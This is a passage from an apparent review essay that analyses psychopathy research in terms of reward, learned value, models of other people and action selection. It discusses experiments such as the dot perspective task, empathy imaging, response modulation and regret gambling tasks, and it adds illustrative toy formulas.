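The learning rule includes the outcome and the expectation of it, but not the conscious feeling of fear, so a man could learn to avoid shocks without ever feeling afraid. But if he has no automatic response to the warning signal, either the earlier shocks didn't properly shape what he now expects, or they never bothered him much. An experimenter could distinguish these by asking him whether he expects a shock and how afraid he is, measuring his skin conductance while he waits, and measuring how unpleasant he finds the shock. If he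 correctly expects the shock and finds it as unpleasant as others do, but his body doesn't react beforehand, the fault is more likely to lie in learned value than in the reward function.

### Which designs can separate sensitivity from learning

Most of the experiments on punishment were not built to choose between these explanations. The table compares those that bear on it most directly.

| Design | How much the outcome matters to the person | How the researchers assess learning | Can it separate sensitivity from learning rate? |
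|---|---|---|---|
| Passive avoidance (Blair and colleagues) | Points vary in size, for wins and losses separately | Number of errors | Not from error counts; a fitted model might, with more than ten presentations |
| Reversal (De Brito and colleagues) | Not measured | Number of errors | No |
| Acting or holding still for money (Oba and colleagues) | One estimate for wins and losses together | Four learning rates | Partly, because people may mind only losses less |
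| Earning points for others (Cutler and colleagues) | Assumed to be the same for every recipient | One learning rate per recipient | No |
| Painful outcomes (Atanassova and colleagues) | Pain sensitivity, measured separately | A fitted model | Yes, if pain sensitivity shows how much people want to avoid pain |
| Calibrated shocks (Dolan) | Made as equal as possible | A fitted model | Yes, if the calibration worked |

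The two studies with the most useful designs tested people from the community, while the experiments on people with a clinical level of psychopathy mostly counted errors. Pauli and Lockwood describe computational work on these disorders as still at an early stage, and most of the modelling studies they cover tested healthy adults with a questionnaire. The obvious next step is to give calibrated shocks to prisoners with and without psychopathy, fit the same model to both groups, and include enough trials to see where each man's learning levels off. That would show only how they learn from their own pain. To find out whether they learn normally from other people's pain, the experimenter would have to replace some of the shocks with a recording of someone in distress, after measuring how much each man dislikes hearing it.

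## Inaccurate or unused models of other people

A person can dislike other people's distress as much as anyone, and learn from it at a normal rate, but still hurt people because he doesn't predict their distress. In the toy example, this was the boy with the faulty world model. Psychologists call the ability to predict what other people think and feel theory of mind.

A person with psychopathy who lies to and manipulates others successfully must have some ability to work out what they think. But he might use that ability only when it serves him.

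### Predicting a feeling, thinking of it and minding it

The complaint that someone "doesn't consider other people" can mean three things. When a boy takes someone else's toy, he may be unable to predict that the owner will be upset, which is a fault in his world model. He may be able to predict it but do so only when something prompts him, which is a fault in how he uses the model. Or he may predict it every time and take the toy anyway because the prediction has little weight in his choice, in which case the fault is in his reward function, his learned values or his policy.

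A small extension of the toy example separates these possibilities. Let a be the share of the owner's distress that the boy foresees when he thinks about it, s the share of occasions on which he thinks about it unprompted, and w the weight he gives it. On average,

Q = 1 − 2asw

For the typical boy, all three numbers are 1, so Q is −1 and he takes the toy 12% of the time. If any one of them falls to 0.25, Q is 0.5 and he takes it 73% of the time.

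| Boy | Usual situation | Reminded to think about the owner | Told how the owner will feel | Answer when asked how she will feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 12% | 12% | 12% | correct |
| Predicts poorly (a = 0.25) | 73% | 73% | 12% | too mild |
| Rarely thinks of it (s = 0.25) | 73% | 12% | 12% | correct |
| Gives it little weight (w = 0.25) | 73% | 73% | 73% | correct |

Asking the boy how the owner will feel tests only a. It cannot detect a low s, because the question makes him think about her. Most theory of mind tests consist of questions like this.

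### Reading other people's feelings

In 2003, Richell and colleagues gave men with and without psychopathy the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Participants see photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. The men with psychopathy did as well as the men without it.

People with psychopathy might have worked out the answers by slow reasoning, which would be little use in a quarrel. A later experiment therefore limited the time for each photograph and compared 39 offenders with psychopathy, 37 offenders without it and 26 men and women who were not offenders. The offenders with psychopathy still had normal overall scores. They were also not especially likely to see hostility in the eyes, which counts against the idea that they attack people because they mistake them for enemies.

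Men with antisocial personality disorder, with or without psychopathy, performed normally on basic tests of theory of mind. They did worse than controls on harder stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without meaning to. They could detect and understand the faux pas but seemed indifferent to its effect on the other person. A low score on a test of understanding can therefore partly reflect indifference.

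People with more psychopathic traits do make some errors when inferring particular emotions. In one brain-scanning experiment, participants inferred what another person was feeling and chose between two emotions. Those with more psychopathic traits were less accurate about fear, happiness and sadness. They also had weaker responses in several brain regions, including the anterior insula, but only when the emotion was fear.

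Chang and colleagues describe the evidence on inferring emotions as mixed. Several experiments found no substantial deficit in adults with psychopathy or young people with callous-unemotional traits. In others, the participants gave normal answers but had unusual brain activity. For example, adolescents with conduct disorder and callous-unemotional traits had a weak amygdala response while they judged cartoons. The researchers measured this response over the whole trial, so the difference may have arisen when the adolescents first reacted to the cartoon, before making any judgement about the characters' minds.

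*The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, includes an experiment by Lockwood and colleagues with 110 young adults. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective, while those with more autistic traits were worse at perspective-taking but shared feelings as much as anyone. In another non-clinical sample, people who scored high on meanness were better than average at working out what others thought and less likely to over-interpret their behaviour. Meanness is the trait most closely tied to indifference, so this result counts against theories that attribute indifference to a failure to understand what others think.

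In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys were asked how much they would care about the consequences of being aggressive. Boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings than comparison boys or autistic boys did, particularly when the aggression was deliberate and got them something. This supports a low w. However, they also said they would care less about their own feelings, and they attributed less fear to themselves. Their indifference may extend beyond other people, or they may have wanted to sound tough.

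Overall, the evidence is against a broad inability to predict what others think and feel, though a narrower problem with fear remains possible. None of these tests measures how often people with psychopathy think about others unprompted. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, argues that those with high callous-unemotional traits can reason about minds but have a reduced tendency to do so. It points out that such children are more focused on themselves and may attack someone who is visibly distressed, especially if they have something to gain. But a boy who notices the distress and gives it little weight would behave the same way, so an experiment has to measure the tendency to think about others' minds separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

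### The dot task

In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested 106 male prisoners on the dot perspective task, which measures whether people register someone else's viewpoint when they have no reason to.

The participant sees a picture of a room with red dots on its walls. A human figure, the avatar, stands in the middle and faces one of the side walls. Before each picture, the participant sees a number and a prompt for whose viewpoint to take. The participant then presses a key to report whether the number matches the number of dots visible from that viewpoint.

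Suppose two dots are in front of the avatar and one is behind it, so the participant sees three dots and the avatar sees only two. If the prompt is "you" and the number is 3, the correct answer is yes, regardless of what the avatar sees. But people typically take about 50 milliseconds longer to answer than when the avatar can see all the dots. Researchers call this delay altercentric interference. When people have to answer from the avatar's viewpoint, what they see themselves also slows them down, which is called egocentric interference.

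The prisoners with psychopathy had normal egocentric interference but lacked the usual altercentric interference. They could report the avatar's viewpoint when the task required it, but it hardly affected them otherwise. In the toy example, *a* seems normal and *s* low. Prisoners with less altercentric interference also had more assault charges.

Laziness or poor memory do not easily explain the result, because the men with psychopathy were better than others at ignoring something irrelevant. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* reports that the avatar wore prison clothes, so the men were not simply ignoring someone unlike themselves. It also quotes Baskin-Sommers's comparison with speaking in front of a class, where most people cannot help noticing when someone yawns or rolls their eyes.

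However, the avatar had no feelings for the prisoners to notice. A man who fails to register how many dots a cartoon figure can see may still notice when someone is crying, since crying is hard to ignore. The link with assault charges makes the finding more relevant to real life, but it is a correlation, and men with different numbers of charges also differ in many other ways.

### Whether the dot task measures perspective-taking

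A more basic objection is that the delay may come from the direction the avatar faces, not from anything participants infer about its mind. A figure facing left draws attention to the left wall, so participants take longer to find any dots on the right wall. Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues, in *Avatars and arrows*, replaced the avatar with an arrow on some trials and found delays of about the same size. Robots have produced similar results, and Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, cite an experiment in which even the direction of a desk fan made a difference.

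Defenders of the task reply that arrows are a poor control because people make them to direct attention. They also cite an experiment in which the avatar wore goggles. The avatar caused a delay when participants believed the goggles were transparent but not when they believed them opaque, although it faced the same way in both cases. If the avatar were only an attention cue, the delay should have been the same with either pair. Another experiment found that White participants took a White avatar's viewpoint more often than a Black avatar's, which is also hard to explain by the avatar's direction alone.

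The goggles result has not held up well. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, tried a similar experiment and found no interference in response times, though there was some sign of it in errors. In their other experiment, participants marked on a number line how many squares they saw, and an avatar of a man and an arrow interfered equally. Marshall and colleagues still suggest that avatars interfere through perspective-taking and arrows through attention. That is possible, but a single cause would explain the equal effects at least as easily.

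In *Beyond avatars and arrows*, Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem with arrows by using an unfamiliar object, which they described to some participants as an alien and to others as a mineral with a front. It interfered equally in both groups, so believing that it had a mind made no difference. The interference disappeared in a version where participants reported only their own viewpoint, which suggests that it came from switching between the two viewpoints. After reporting what the alien could see, people may find it hard to stop tracking which way it faces. But Westra and colleagues note that human avatars and arrows can interfere even without switching, so switching is not the whole explanation.

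Holland, Shin and Phillips (2021) combined data from 23 experiments with 1,381 people in *Do you see what I see?*. In the original task, the avatar always faces the dots it can see, but later versions separate the direction it faces from what it can see, for example with blindfolds or barriers. Direction had a large effect on response times. What the avatar could see had a smaller effect, which was only just significant (p = 0.044) and was larger when participants also had to report the avatar's viewpoint. The analysis was preliminary and used data from 11 of the 50 papers that Holland and colleagues had identified.

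Gardner and Thorn reduced the influence of attention by showing the number after the picture, so that participants responded to a digit in the centre of the screen. In their first experiment, with 77 participants, the delay shrank to about 15 milliseconds. Participants still made more errors when the two viewpoints differed, but further experiments showed this happened only when they had to keep both viewpoints in mind. Gardner and Thorn conclude that attention and the effort of selecting a viewpoint explain the results without any automatic mind-reading. They say this casts doubt on earlier findings in conditions including psychopathy.

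Drayton and colleagues' result still needs an explanation, since men with psychopathy differed from other prisoners on the same task. If the delay comes from attention, these men's attention may be drawn less strongly to where another person is facing. But among 65 men from the general population, psychopathic traits were unrelated to how strongly another person's gaze, or an arrow, directed their attention. This is weak evidence about prisoners, because few of those 65 men would have had high psychopathy scores.

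If the delay comes from switching, the men with psychopathy may be unusually good at dropping a viewpoint they no longer need. That would be a difference in attention during goal pursuit, which the next section covers. Normal egocentric interference does not rule out this explanation, because a participant reporting the avatar's viewpoint still sees all the dots, so his own view can distract him whether or not he has just had to report it.

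Two changes would make the task more informative in prisons. Replacing the avatar with an arrow on some trials would show whether the difference is specific to people, and including a block with no questions about the avatar would remove the switching. If psychopathy reduced interference from avatars but not from arrows, even in that block, the case for a low s would be much stronger.

In *Confusing my viewpoint with his*, Bigot, Tiberi and colleagues tested 21 forensic inpatients with antisocial personality disorder, using a different perspective-taking task that could separate a person's focus on himself from his ability to keep the two viewpoints apart. The inpatients had unusual difficulty keeping the viewpoints apart. Confusing another person's view with one's own is nearly the opposite of being unaffected by it, which is another reason not to apply findings about antisocial personality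 disorder to psychopathy.

### Spontaneous and instructed empathy

Brain imaging has shown a similar pattern for feelings. *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert et al., 2013) compared 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 controls. Participants watched short films of two hands interacting emotionally, such as one stroking or hitting the other. They also received similar touches themselves, so the researchers could identify which brain regions responded when participants were touched.

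When the participants just watched the films, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the controls. The researchers then asked everyone to empathize with the people in the films, and the difference between the groups became much smaller. Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, who worked on the study, use this result to distinguish the ability to empathize when trying to from the propensity to do so without being asked.

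This distinction affects much of the evidence for a reward fault. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most experiments on emotion in psychopathy use passive viewing, in which participants look at pictures while researchers record their reactions. A weak reaction shows that a person doesn't respond normally in that situation, but he may still be able to. He may be paying little attention to the emotional part of the picture or lack a motive to respond. Most of the skin conductance and startle experiments described earlier have this limitation.

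It also applies to *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, in which 19 offenders with high psychopathic traits watched faces and listened to laughter and crying. Their brain regions involved in movement and touch responded less than those of controls to almost every expression, including happy ones. A general failure to attend to other people would explain such a broad difference at least as well as a specific insensitivity to distress.

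Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people, like people with psychopathy, can respond fairly normally when instructions encourage them to empathize, and abnormally when they don't. Autistic people are not typically callous, so a low propensity to empathize spontaneously seems unable to explain psychopathy by itself, unless it takes a different form in psychopathy than in autism.

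Instructing people with psychopathy to imagine another person's pain does not always restore a typical response. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The men looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to somebody else. Those with high scores responded typically when they imagined their own pain but not when they imagined another person's.

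Decety and colleagues tested about twice as many men with psychopathy as Meffert and colleagues did, but the experiments may not conflict. Meffert and colleagues looked at brain regions that respond to a person's own experience of touch, while Decety and colleagues also examined how regions involved in emotion and value work together. An offender could vividly imagine another person's pain without finding it unpleasant.

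### What an instruction can show about reward

Byrnes hypothesizes that a social circuit computes a reward, r_social = A × F × V, where A is arousal, F is negative if a person regards the other as an enemy, and V is the other's apparent feelings. An instruction to empathize may restore V by getting a person to pay attention, but the reward is still unusual if A is low or F is negative. A normal brain response under instruction therefore shows that a person can represent someone else's feelings, as a torturer might also need to, but not that he cares about them.

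An instruction also adds a new motive, because a prisoner told to "feel with this person" knows what the researchers want and may try to please them. He might produce the feeling by remembering a time when someone hit him. If he doesn't, he may be unable to, or he may not have tried.

The toy example suggests that a better test is whether a reminder changes what people do. The reminder should draw attention to the other person without implying that the participant ought to care. Before each choice between money and sparing someone a loud noise, the experimenter could ask which of two faces that person will make on hearing it. A man who usually doesn't think about others should then take the money less often, like the boy whose rate falls from 73% to 12%. A man who answers correctly but takes the money just as often as before gives the other person's feelings little weight. But he might have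 learned from a harsh life that concern for others doesn't benefit him, so the test would not show that his innate reward is unusual.

A low propensity to think about others' feelings may itself result from weak social reward, because people who find little reward in those feelings have less reason to form the habit. The experiments on adults cannot show which came first.

### Fear and the eyes

A person may also fail to notice a feeling because he is looking in the wrong place. Fear shows mainly in the eyes, which open wide, while happiness is easy to recognize from the mouth. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues studied a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, who was very poor at recognizing fear in faces. She did not spontaneously look at people's eyes. When the researchers told her to, she recognized fear normally, so she evidently still knew what it looks like.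 But she stopped looking at the eyes once they stopped reminding her.

Mark Dadds and colleagues tested the same idea in 2006 with boys with callous-unemotional traits. The boys were worse than others at recognizing fear when they could look wherever they liked. When the experimenter told them to look at the eyes, the deficit disappeared, at least temporarily.

These boys seem to have a good model of other people that lacks the right input. This could also explain why men with psychopathy do well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Its photographs show only the eyes, so participants don't have to decide where to look. A man who would normally miss the fear in a face because he was looking at the mouth could still get a perfect score.

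The similarity to the woman with amygdala damage does not show that the boys' amygdalas are damaged. People also look away from eyes out of boredom, shyness or hostility, among other reasons. A boy who isn't interested in others' feelings might learn that he has little to gain from looking. The five-week-old babies' weak preference for faces is more consistent with an early difference in attention, but Bedford and colleagues did not test attention to the eyes.

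Recognizing fear is also different from being bothered by it. Dadds and colleagues tested whether the boys could identify fear, which a boy could learn to do perfectly without becoming any kinder. If directing his gaze also restored a normal bodily reaction and made him less willing to frighten people, his reward function would seem to be intact but lacking input. If it improved only his score, he would recognize fear better but remain just as indifferent to it.

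### Using advice from other people

A model of other people includes a judgement of how much to trust them. In Brazil and colleagues' experiment with the rectangles and the partner's advice, 36 women each made 290 choices. The experimenter played the partner from behind a screen, and a computer generated the advice. The participants knew that the partner might have a reason to mislead them, and the reliability of the advice changed over time.

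The model separates what a woman has learned about the advice from how much she uses it. If p is the probability that the advice is right, she acts as if it were

p′ = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(p − 0.5)))

where γ (the Greek letter gamma) measures how strongly the information affects her. Suppose two women have both learned that the partner is right 70% of the time. With γ = 10, the first treats the advice as 88% reliable. With γ = 2, the second treats it as only 60% reliable. They know the same thing about the partner but give it different weight.

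Women who considered themselves charming and good at influencing others used the advice less (a correlation of −0.34), and so did women who were less prone to anxiety (−0.32). Brazil and colleagues suggest that people who manipulate others expect others to manipulate them. If so, these women have a suspicious model of the partner and use it sensibly. They also suggest that less anxious people may mind less about ignoring someone's advice. The experiment did not measure what participants thought of the partner, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

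The model assumed that every woman learned the reliability of the advice in the same near-optimal way, so a slow learner could look like someone who ignores advice. Brazil and colleagues checked this with a second model that estimated learning rates, and its estimates of γ for advice correlated at 0.84 with the original ones. Slow learning is unlikely to explain most of the result. The small sample is a bigger concern, particularly because the researchers deliberately recruited many women with very high or very low scores, which tends to exaggerate correlations.

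The result also has little to do with callousness. Coldheartedness was one of the eight traits in the questionnaire, but it was not among the best predictors of advice use. The advice served only to help the women earn points, and a person could ignore it while caring a great deal about the partner.

### Beliefs about oneself and the absence of remorse

Remorse requires a model of oneself as well as of the victim. A man who knows that he hurt someone may feel no remorse because he doesn't conclude that he did anything bad. Prosser and colleagues (2018) built a theory of psychopathy on this idea. They treat the brain as constantly updating its beliefs by Bayesian inference, which combines existing beliefs with new evidence, weighting each by how reliable it seems. They propose that people with psychopathy hold entrenched false beliefs about themselves that keep shame and a sense of worthlessness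 out of consciousness. The theory is meant to explain both the lack of remorse and the inflated self-image.

A simplified example shows how such a belief could survive. Let m be a man's opinion of himself, from −1 (worthless) to +1 (admirable), and let x be what his latest action suggests about him. If k is how many times more reliable his existing opinion seems to him than the new evidence, his new opinion is

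(km + x)/(k + 1)

Suppose he thinks he is admirable (m = 1) and then does something cruel (x = −1). If he considers his existing opinion of himself and this new evidence equally reliable (k = 1), his opinion drops to 0. If he considers his existing opinion nine times as reliable (k = 9), it drops only to 0.8. He may therefore know exactly how much his victim suffered and still think almost as well of himself as before.

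The evidence for this theory is indirect. Prosser and colleagues showed in simulations that abnormal inference could produce these traits, and argued that brain research is compatible with their model. They did not fit the model to the choices or beliefs of people with psychopathy. Hidden shame is also difficult to test for, because a man who says he feels none fits the theory as well as one who admits to it.

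If the theory is right that a person with psychopathy lacks remorse because he is protecting his self-image, he should react normally when a stranger is hurt and nobody could blame him. But in Blair and colleagues' 1997 experiment, men with psychopathy responded weakly to pictures of strangers in distress. Defensive beliefs might explain how a man avoids guilt after hurting someone, but they don't readily explain this weak response.

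## Attention, inhibition and the choice of action

A boy may dislike the owner's crying, learn from it at a normal rate and know that it is coming, and still take the toy. In the earlier example, he did so because he had a constant bias towards acting. He might also become so intent on the toy that he notices nothing else, or start reaching and be unable to stop. In each case he would want and know the same things as other boys, and the fault would lie in how he chooses what to do.

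### The response modulation hypothesis

The psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues think that people with psychopathy respond normally to threats and punishments when they attend to them. While pursuing a goal, most people still notice a warning unrelated to it and pause to take it in. According to the response modulation hypothesis, people with psychopathy fail to shift their attention in this way. *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* describes the resulting deficits as specific to certain situations.

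According to the hypothesis, the boy takes in the owner's distress as any child would if she starts crying before he has noticed the toy, but hardly registers it if he is already reaching. In the formula Q = 1 − 2asw, s is the share of occasions on which he thinks of her distress unprompted, so s depends on what he is doing. Her distress is worth −2 to him in both cases, but if s is 1 before he sets his mind on the toy and 0.25 afterwards, he takes the toy 12% of the time when she cries early and 73% when she cries late.

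The hypothesis applies to any information irrelevant to a person's goal, not just information about other people. A boy who overlooks the crying should also overlook a wasp sitting on the toy, so the same fault could lead him to harm himself. The hypothesis could also explain why the avatar's viewpoint did not slow down prisoners with psychopathy in the dot task. When a prisoner reports what he himself sees, the avatar's viewpoint is irrelevant to his goal. If he screens out irrelevant information, that viewpoint should not interfere with his response, and he should find an arrow just as easy to ignore.

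### Punishment with and without rewards

In 1970 Schmauk reported that people with psychopathy were worse than controls at avoiding electric shocks but not at avoiding the loss of money, which looked like a lack of fear. Newman, Widom and Nathan found in 1985 that delinquents with psychopathy were also bad at avoiding the loss of money if they could win it too. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, which Newman and David Kosson published in 1986, extended this to sixty male prisoners. Those with psychopathy made more avoidance errors than the others only when they could win money as well as lose it.

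Minding losses less would not necessarily cause extra errors in both versions. Suppose losing a point is worth −1 to a typical man and −0.25 to an insensitive one. In the version with rewards, neither man knows at first which numbers win, and the hope of winning adds 0.5 to the value of responding. Responding to a losing number then has an expected value of −0.5 for the typical man and +0.25 for the insensitive man. If both men almost always choose the option with the higher value, the insensitive man will avoid the losing numbers when there is nothing to win and respond to them when there is, which is the pattern Newman and Kosson found. This pattern counts against low sensitivity only if people choose somewhat erratically. With β = 2, for example, the insensitive man would respond to losing numbers 38% of the time even without rewards, compared with 12% for the typical man.

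### Startle and the focus of attention

The startle reflex avoids this problem because it is not a choice. Newman, Curtin and colleagues used it in *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders* (2010) to compare the attention account with the view that psychopathy involves a basic lack of fear. The prisoners knew which signals meant a shock might follow. Their task required them to attend to these signals in one condition and to something else in the others. The researchers measured how much harder the men blinked at a noise when a threat signal was present.

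Men with psychopathy showed a normal increase in startle when the task directed their attention to the signal that threatened a shock, but a smaller increase than other prisoners when it directed their attention elsewhere. If shocks were innately less unpleasant for them, or if they had not connected the signal with the shock, the increase should have been small in both conditions.

A defender of low sensitivity could reply that people attend to what matters to them, so a man who cares little about a threat may ignore it whenever he has something else to do. *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, 2011) reports an experiment with 87 prisoners that varied both the focus of their task and whether the threat signal came before or after the information they needed for it. Men with psychopathy startled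 less only when they were already concentrating on something else when the threat appeared. If they had simply cared little about threats, they should have ignored them in either order.

The effect of order is the best evidence that attention causes the weak fear response. However, it comes from one of four conditions in a moderate sample, and the same group ran both experiments. More general support comes from *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, in which people with psychopathy produced a wide range of emotional responses when researchers asked them to try. According to the paper, this is consistent with response modulation, although the experiment did not test it.

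Blair and colleagues' slide experiment is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The men had nothing to do except look at the slides, so no other goal competed for their attention. Those with psychopathy nevertheless responded weakly to slides of people in distress and normally to threatening slides. An attentional limit that depends only on relevance to a goal should have weakened both responses or neither. Any private goal, such as getting back to their cells, would also have distracted them from the threatening slides.

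The attention hypothesis also has trouble explaining a lack of remorse. Once a robbery is over, the robber's goal no longer narrows his attention, and he may have years in prison to think about the victim. If he responds normally to whatever he attends to, he should feel remorse at some point. The hypothesis can explain why he ignored the victim's distress during the robbery, but it needs another assumption to explain why he feels no remorse later. He may avoid thinking about the victim, or he may have learned too little about the victim's feelings during the robbery to have much to think about.

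### Failed and partial replications

Other tests of the hypothesis have had mixed results. Arnett and Smith (1997) compared several explanations in two studies of offenders who combined psychopathy with low anxiety. In the first, the heart rate and response speed results best fitted an unusually strong reaction to reward and poor response modulation. The second did not clearly support any explanation.

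An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths*, contradicted their prediction that the hearts of prisoners with psychopathy would beat faster after a punishment than other prisoners' hearts. They had reasoned that a man who keeps pursuing rewards should remain excited. The hearts of the prisoners with psychopathy beat more slowly, and Arnett and Smith also recorded fewer skin conductance responses in them, which suggests that punishment affected them less. Yet they learned to avoid punishment as well as the other prisoners did, so the weak bodily response did not prevent learning. That response could reflect low sensitivity to punishment or attention fixed on the rewards, and the task does not show which explanation is right.

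Burley and colleagues tested whether varying attention would reveal an effect of psychopathy on responses to negative images. According to *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, they found no such effect.

The P3, a brainwave that follows events that catch a person's attention, provides a different kind of test. In *Differentiating Psychopathy from General Antisociality Using the P3*, offenders with and without psychopathy both had a smaller P3 than healthy people, and the two groups of offenders did not differ in its overall size. But those with psychopathy resembled healthy people in how they divided their attention between the targets they were looking for and unexpected events outside the task. If they generally screened out whatever their goal did not require, they should have responded unusually weakly to the unexpected events relative to the targets.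 Newman's group could answer that looking for occasional targets is too undemanding to absorb anyone, but the hypothesis then needs an independent measure of absorption, because otherwise any normal result could be attributed to too little of it.

None of these experiments tested whether people with psychopathy would mind others' distress if they attended to it, which is the claim that matters most for callousness. An experimenter could adapt the 2011 design by replacing the threat signal with a recording of someone in pain, played before or after the prisoner starts concentrating on a task that earns him money. Pressing a second button would stop the pain at a small cost. If the response modulation account is right, men with psychopathy should press it as often as other prisoners when the recording comes first. If they instead have a weak innate response to distress, they should press it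 less often than other prisoners in either order.

### Regret that does not guide choice

A person may also attend to the consequences of a choice, and dislike them, without taking them into account next time. *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (Baskin-Sommers, Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz, 2016) studied this through regret, the feeling that a different choice would have turned out better. According to IBTimes UK's *Psychopaths feel regret, they just can't use it to adapt their behaviour*, 62 men chose between two wheels of fortune marked with possible scores (−210, −70, +70 and +210) and their probabilities. After each spin they rated how disappointed or pleased they were, and they could compare their score with what the other wheel would have given them.

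Choices between two wheels of fortune can reveal whether someone anticipates regret. For example, wheel A might give +70 points three times in four and −210 otherwise, while wheel B gives −70 three times in four and +210 otherwise. Both average zero and are equally variable. But someone who picks A may lose 210 when B would have won them 210, a difference of 420 points, whereas the most they can miss by picking B is 140. Someone who wants to avoid a large regret should therefore choose B. So should someone who is only afraid of losing 210 points, and separating the two motives takes many different pairs of wheels.

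Men with more psychopathic traits felt about as much regret after a bad choice as men with fewer, but they made riskier choices and gave less weight to the regret that each wheel might bring. In Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017), Joshua Buckholtz compares this to "a blindness to future regret".

The researchers attribute the result to poor "forward models", meaning predictions that combine rules, costs and goals with the value of the options. That would be a fault in the world model or in its use. But a man might make the same choices if he predicted his regret correctly and gave it little weight. Asking the men beforehand how each outcome would make them feel could separate these explanations, as with the owner's distress in the toy example. Men who cannot foresee their regret would give answers that don't match their later ratings, while men who only needed a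 reminder would choose more carefully after being asked.

The extent to which the men's choices took future regret into account predicted whether they had been in prison, and it weakened the link between psychopathy and incarceration. The amount of regret they reported after the spins did not predict whether they had been in prison. Buckholtz suggests that sensitivity to future regret may protect people with psychopathy from ending up in prison. However, any time in prison came before the task, so prison may have changed how the men make choices.

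Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds* notes that the participants showed signs of antisocial behaviour, such as crime or drug use, but had no formal diagnosis. The researchers measured psychopathy with a self-report questionnaire. Hughes, Dolan and Stout, in *Regret in the context of unobtained rewards in criminal offenders*, compared 60 prisoners with 20 people outside prison on a simulated gambling task and found that the prisoners felt less regret. Both results can be right if crime or imprisonment reduces regret but psychopathy itself does not.

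Even if people with psychopathy feel normal regret, they may not feel remorse. Medical Xpress' *Psychopaths can regret bad decisions* (2016) distinguishes regret, which concerns oneself, from remorse, which involves another person. The men in this experiment regretted losing their own points, but a man could regret picking the wrong wheel and still feel nothing about having hurt someone.

Feeling regret without using it is not unique to psychopathy either. The review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* describes people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt more regret than others in a similar gambling task but were less inclined to use counterfactual comparisons. People with this disorder are not typically callous, so while failing to act on anticipated regret may help to explain reckless decisions, it cannot by itself produce a person who harms others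 without remorse.

### Prefrontal regulation of value signals

Buckholtz also worked on a study of how prisoners weigh rewards now against rewards later. Hosking, Kastman and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy*, scanned male prisoners while they chose between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount after a delay. There were 49 of them, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why psychopathic brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017). A common model of such choices uses the same kind of curve as social discounting, with delay in place of social distance:

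v = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k measures how quickly value falls with time. For example, someone with k = 0.01 values 30 dollars in thirty days at about 23 dollars and prefers it to 20 dollars today. Someone with k = 0.05 values it at 12 dollars and takes the 20. Estimating the value of each option to each man lets researchers look for brain activity that rises and falls with it.

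In men with higher psychopathy scores, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose more steeply with value. Their nucleus accumbens was also more weakly connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, meaning that the spontaneous activity of the two regions was less closely related. In men with low scores, stronger connectivity went with a smaller value signal, as if the prefrontal cortex were suppressing it. This relationship disappeared at higher scores. Men with weaker regulation by this measure had more criminal convictions.

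One interpretation is that people with psychopathy value money as others do, but that the signal influences their choices without the usual restraint. This would put the fault close to the policy. The results also fit a difference in reward, since the signal would be larger if the money meant more to these men. Connectivity doesn't settle the matter. A correlation between two regions cannot show which affects the other, so "regulation" is an inference. Raising or lowering prefrontal activity and measuring the change in the accumbens would be a more direct test.

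### How a bias towards acting imitates reward sensitivity

In many go/no-go experiments, people press a button to earn rewards and hold still to avoid punishments. Because earning a reward always requires pressing, a person who presses too often may be sensitive to reward or may just tend to press. Pauli and Lockwood report that a 2022 study of healthy young people by Pauli and colleagues found that impulsive responding can mimic reward sensitivity in this kind of task.

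The choice rule with a bias b towards pressing is

P(press) = 1/(1 + exp(−(βQ + b)))

where Q is the value of pressing minus the value of holding still. Take β = 2, and suppose that wins and losses are worth +1 and −1 to a typical person. Now compare someone with the same values and b = 1 with someone who has no bias but for whom wins are worth 1.5 and losses only −0.5. In the usual task, both press 95% of the time for a picture that wins and 27% of the time for a picture that loses. No number of trials would separate them.

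Adding the two missing combinations does, as in the four-condition task that Richter and Oba used. The table assumes that participants have finished learning and that the correct response always works.

| Person | Press to win | Hold still to avoid losing | Hold still to win | Press to avoid losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 88% | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| Biased towards pressing | 95% | 27% | 27% | 95% |
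| Wins count more, losses less | 95% | 27% | 5% | 73% |

The figures show how often each person presses. The first two conditions make up the usual task, in which the last two people behave identically and so cannot be told apart. When holding still is rewarded, the biased person presses too often, while the person keen on rewards almost always holds still. Letting people choose between two buttons on every trial also removes this problem.

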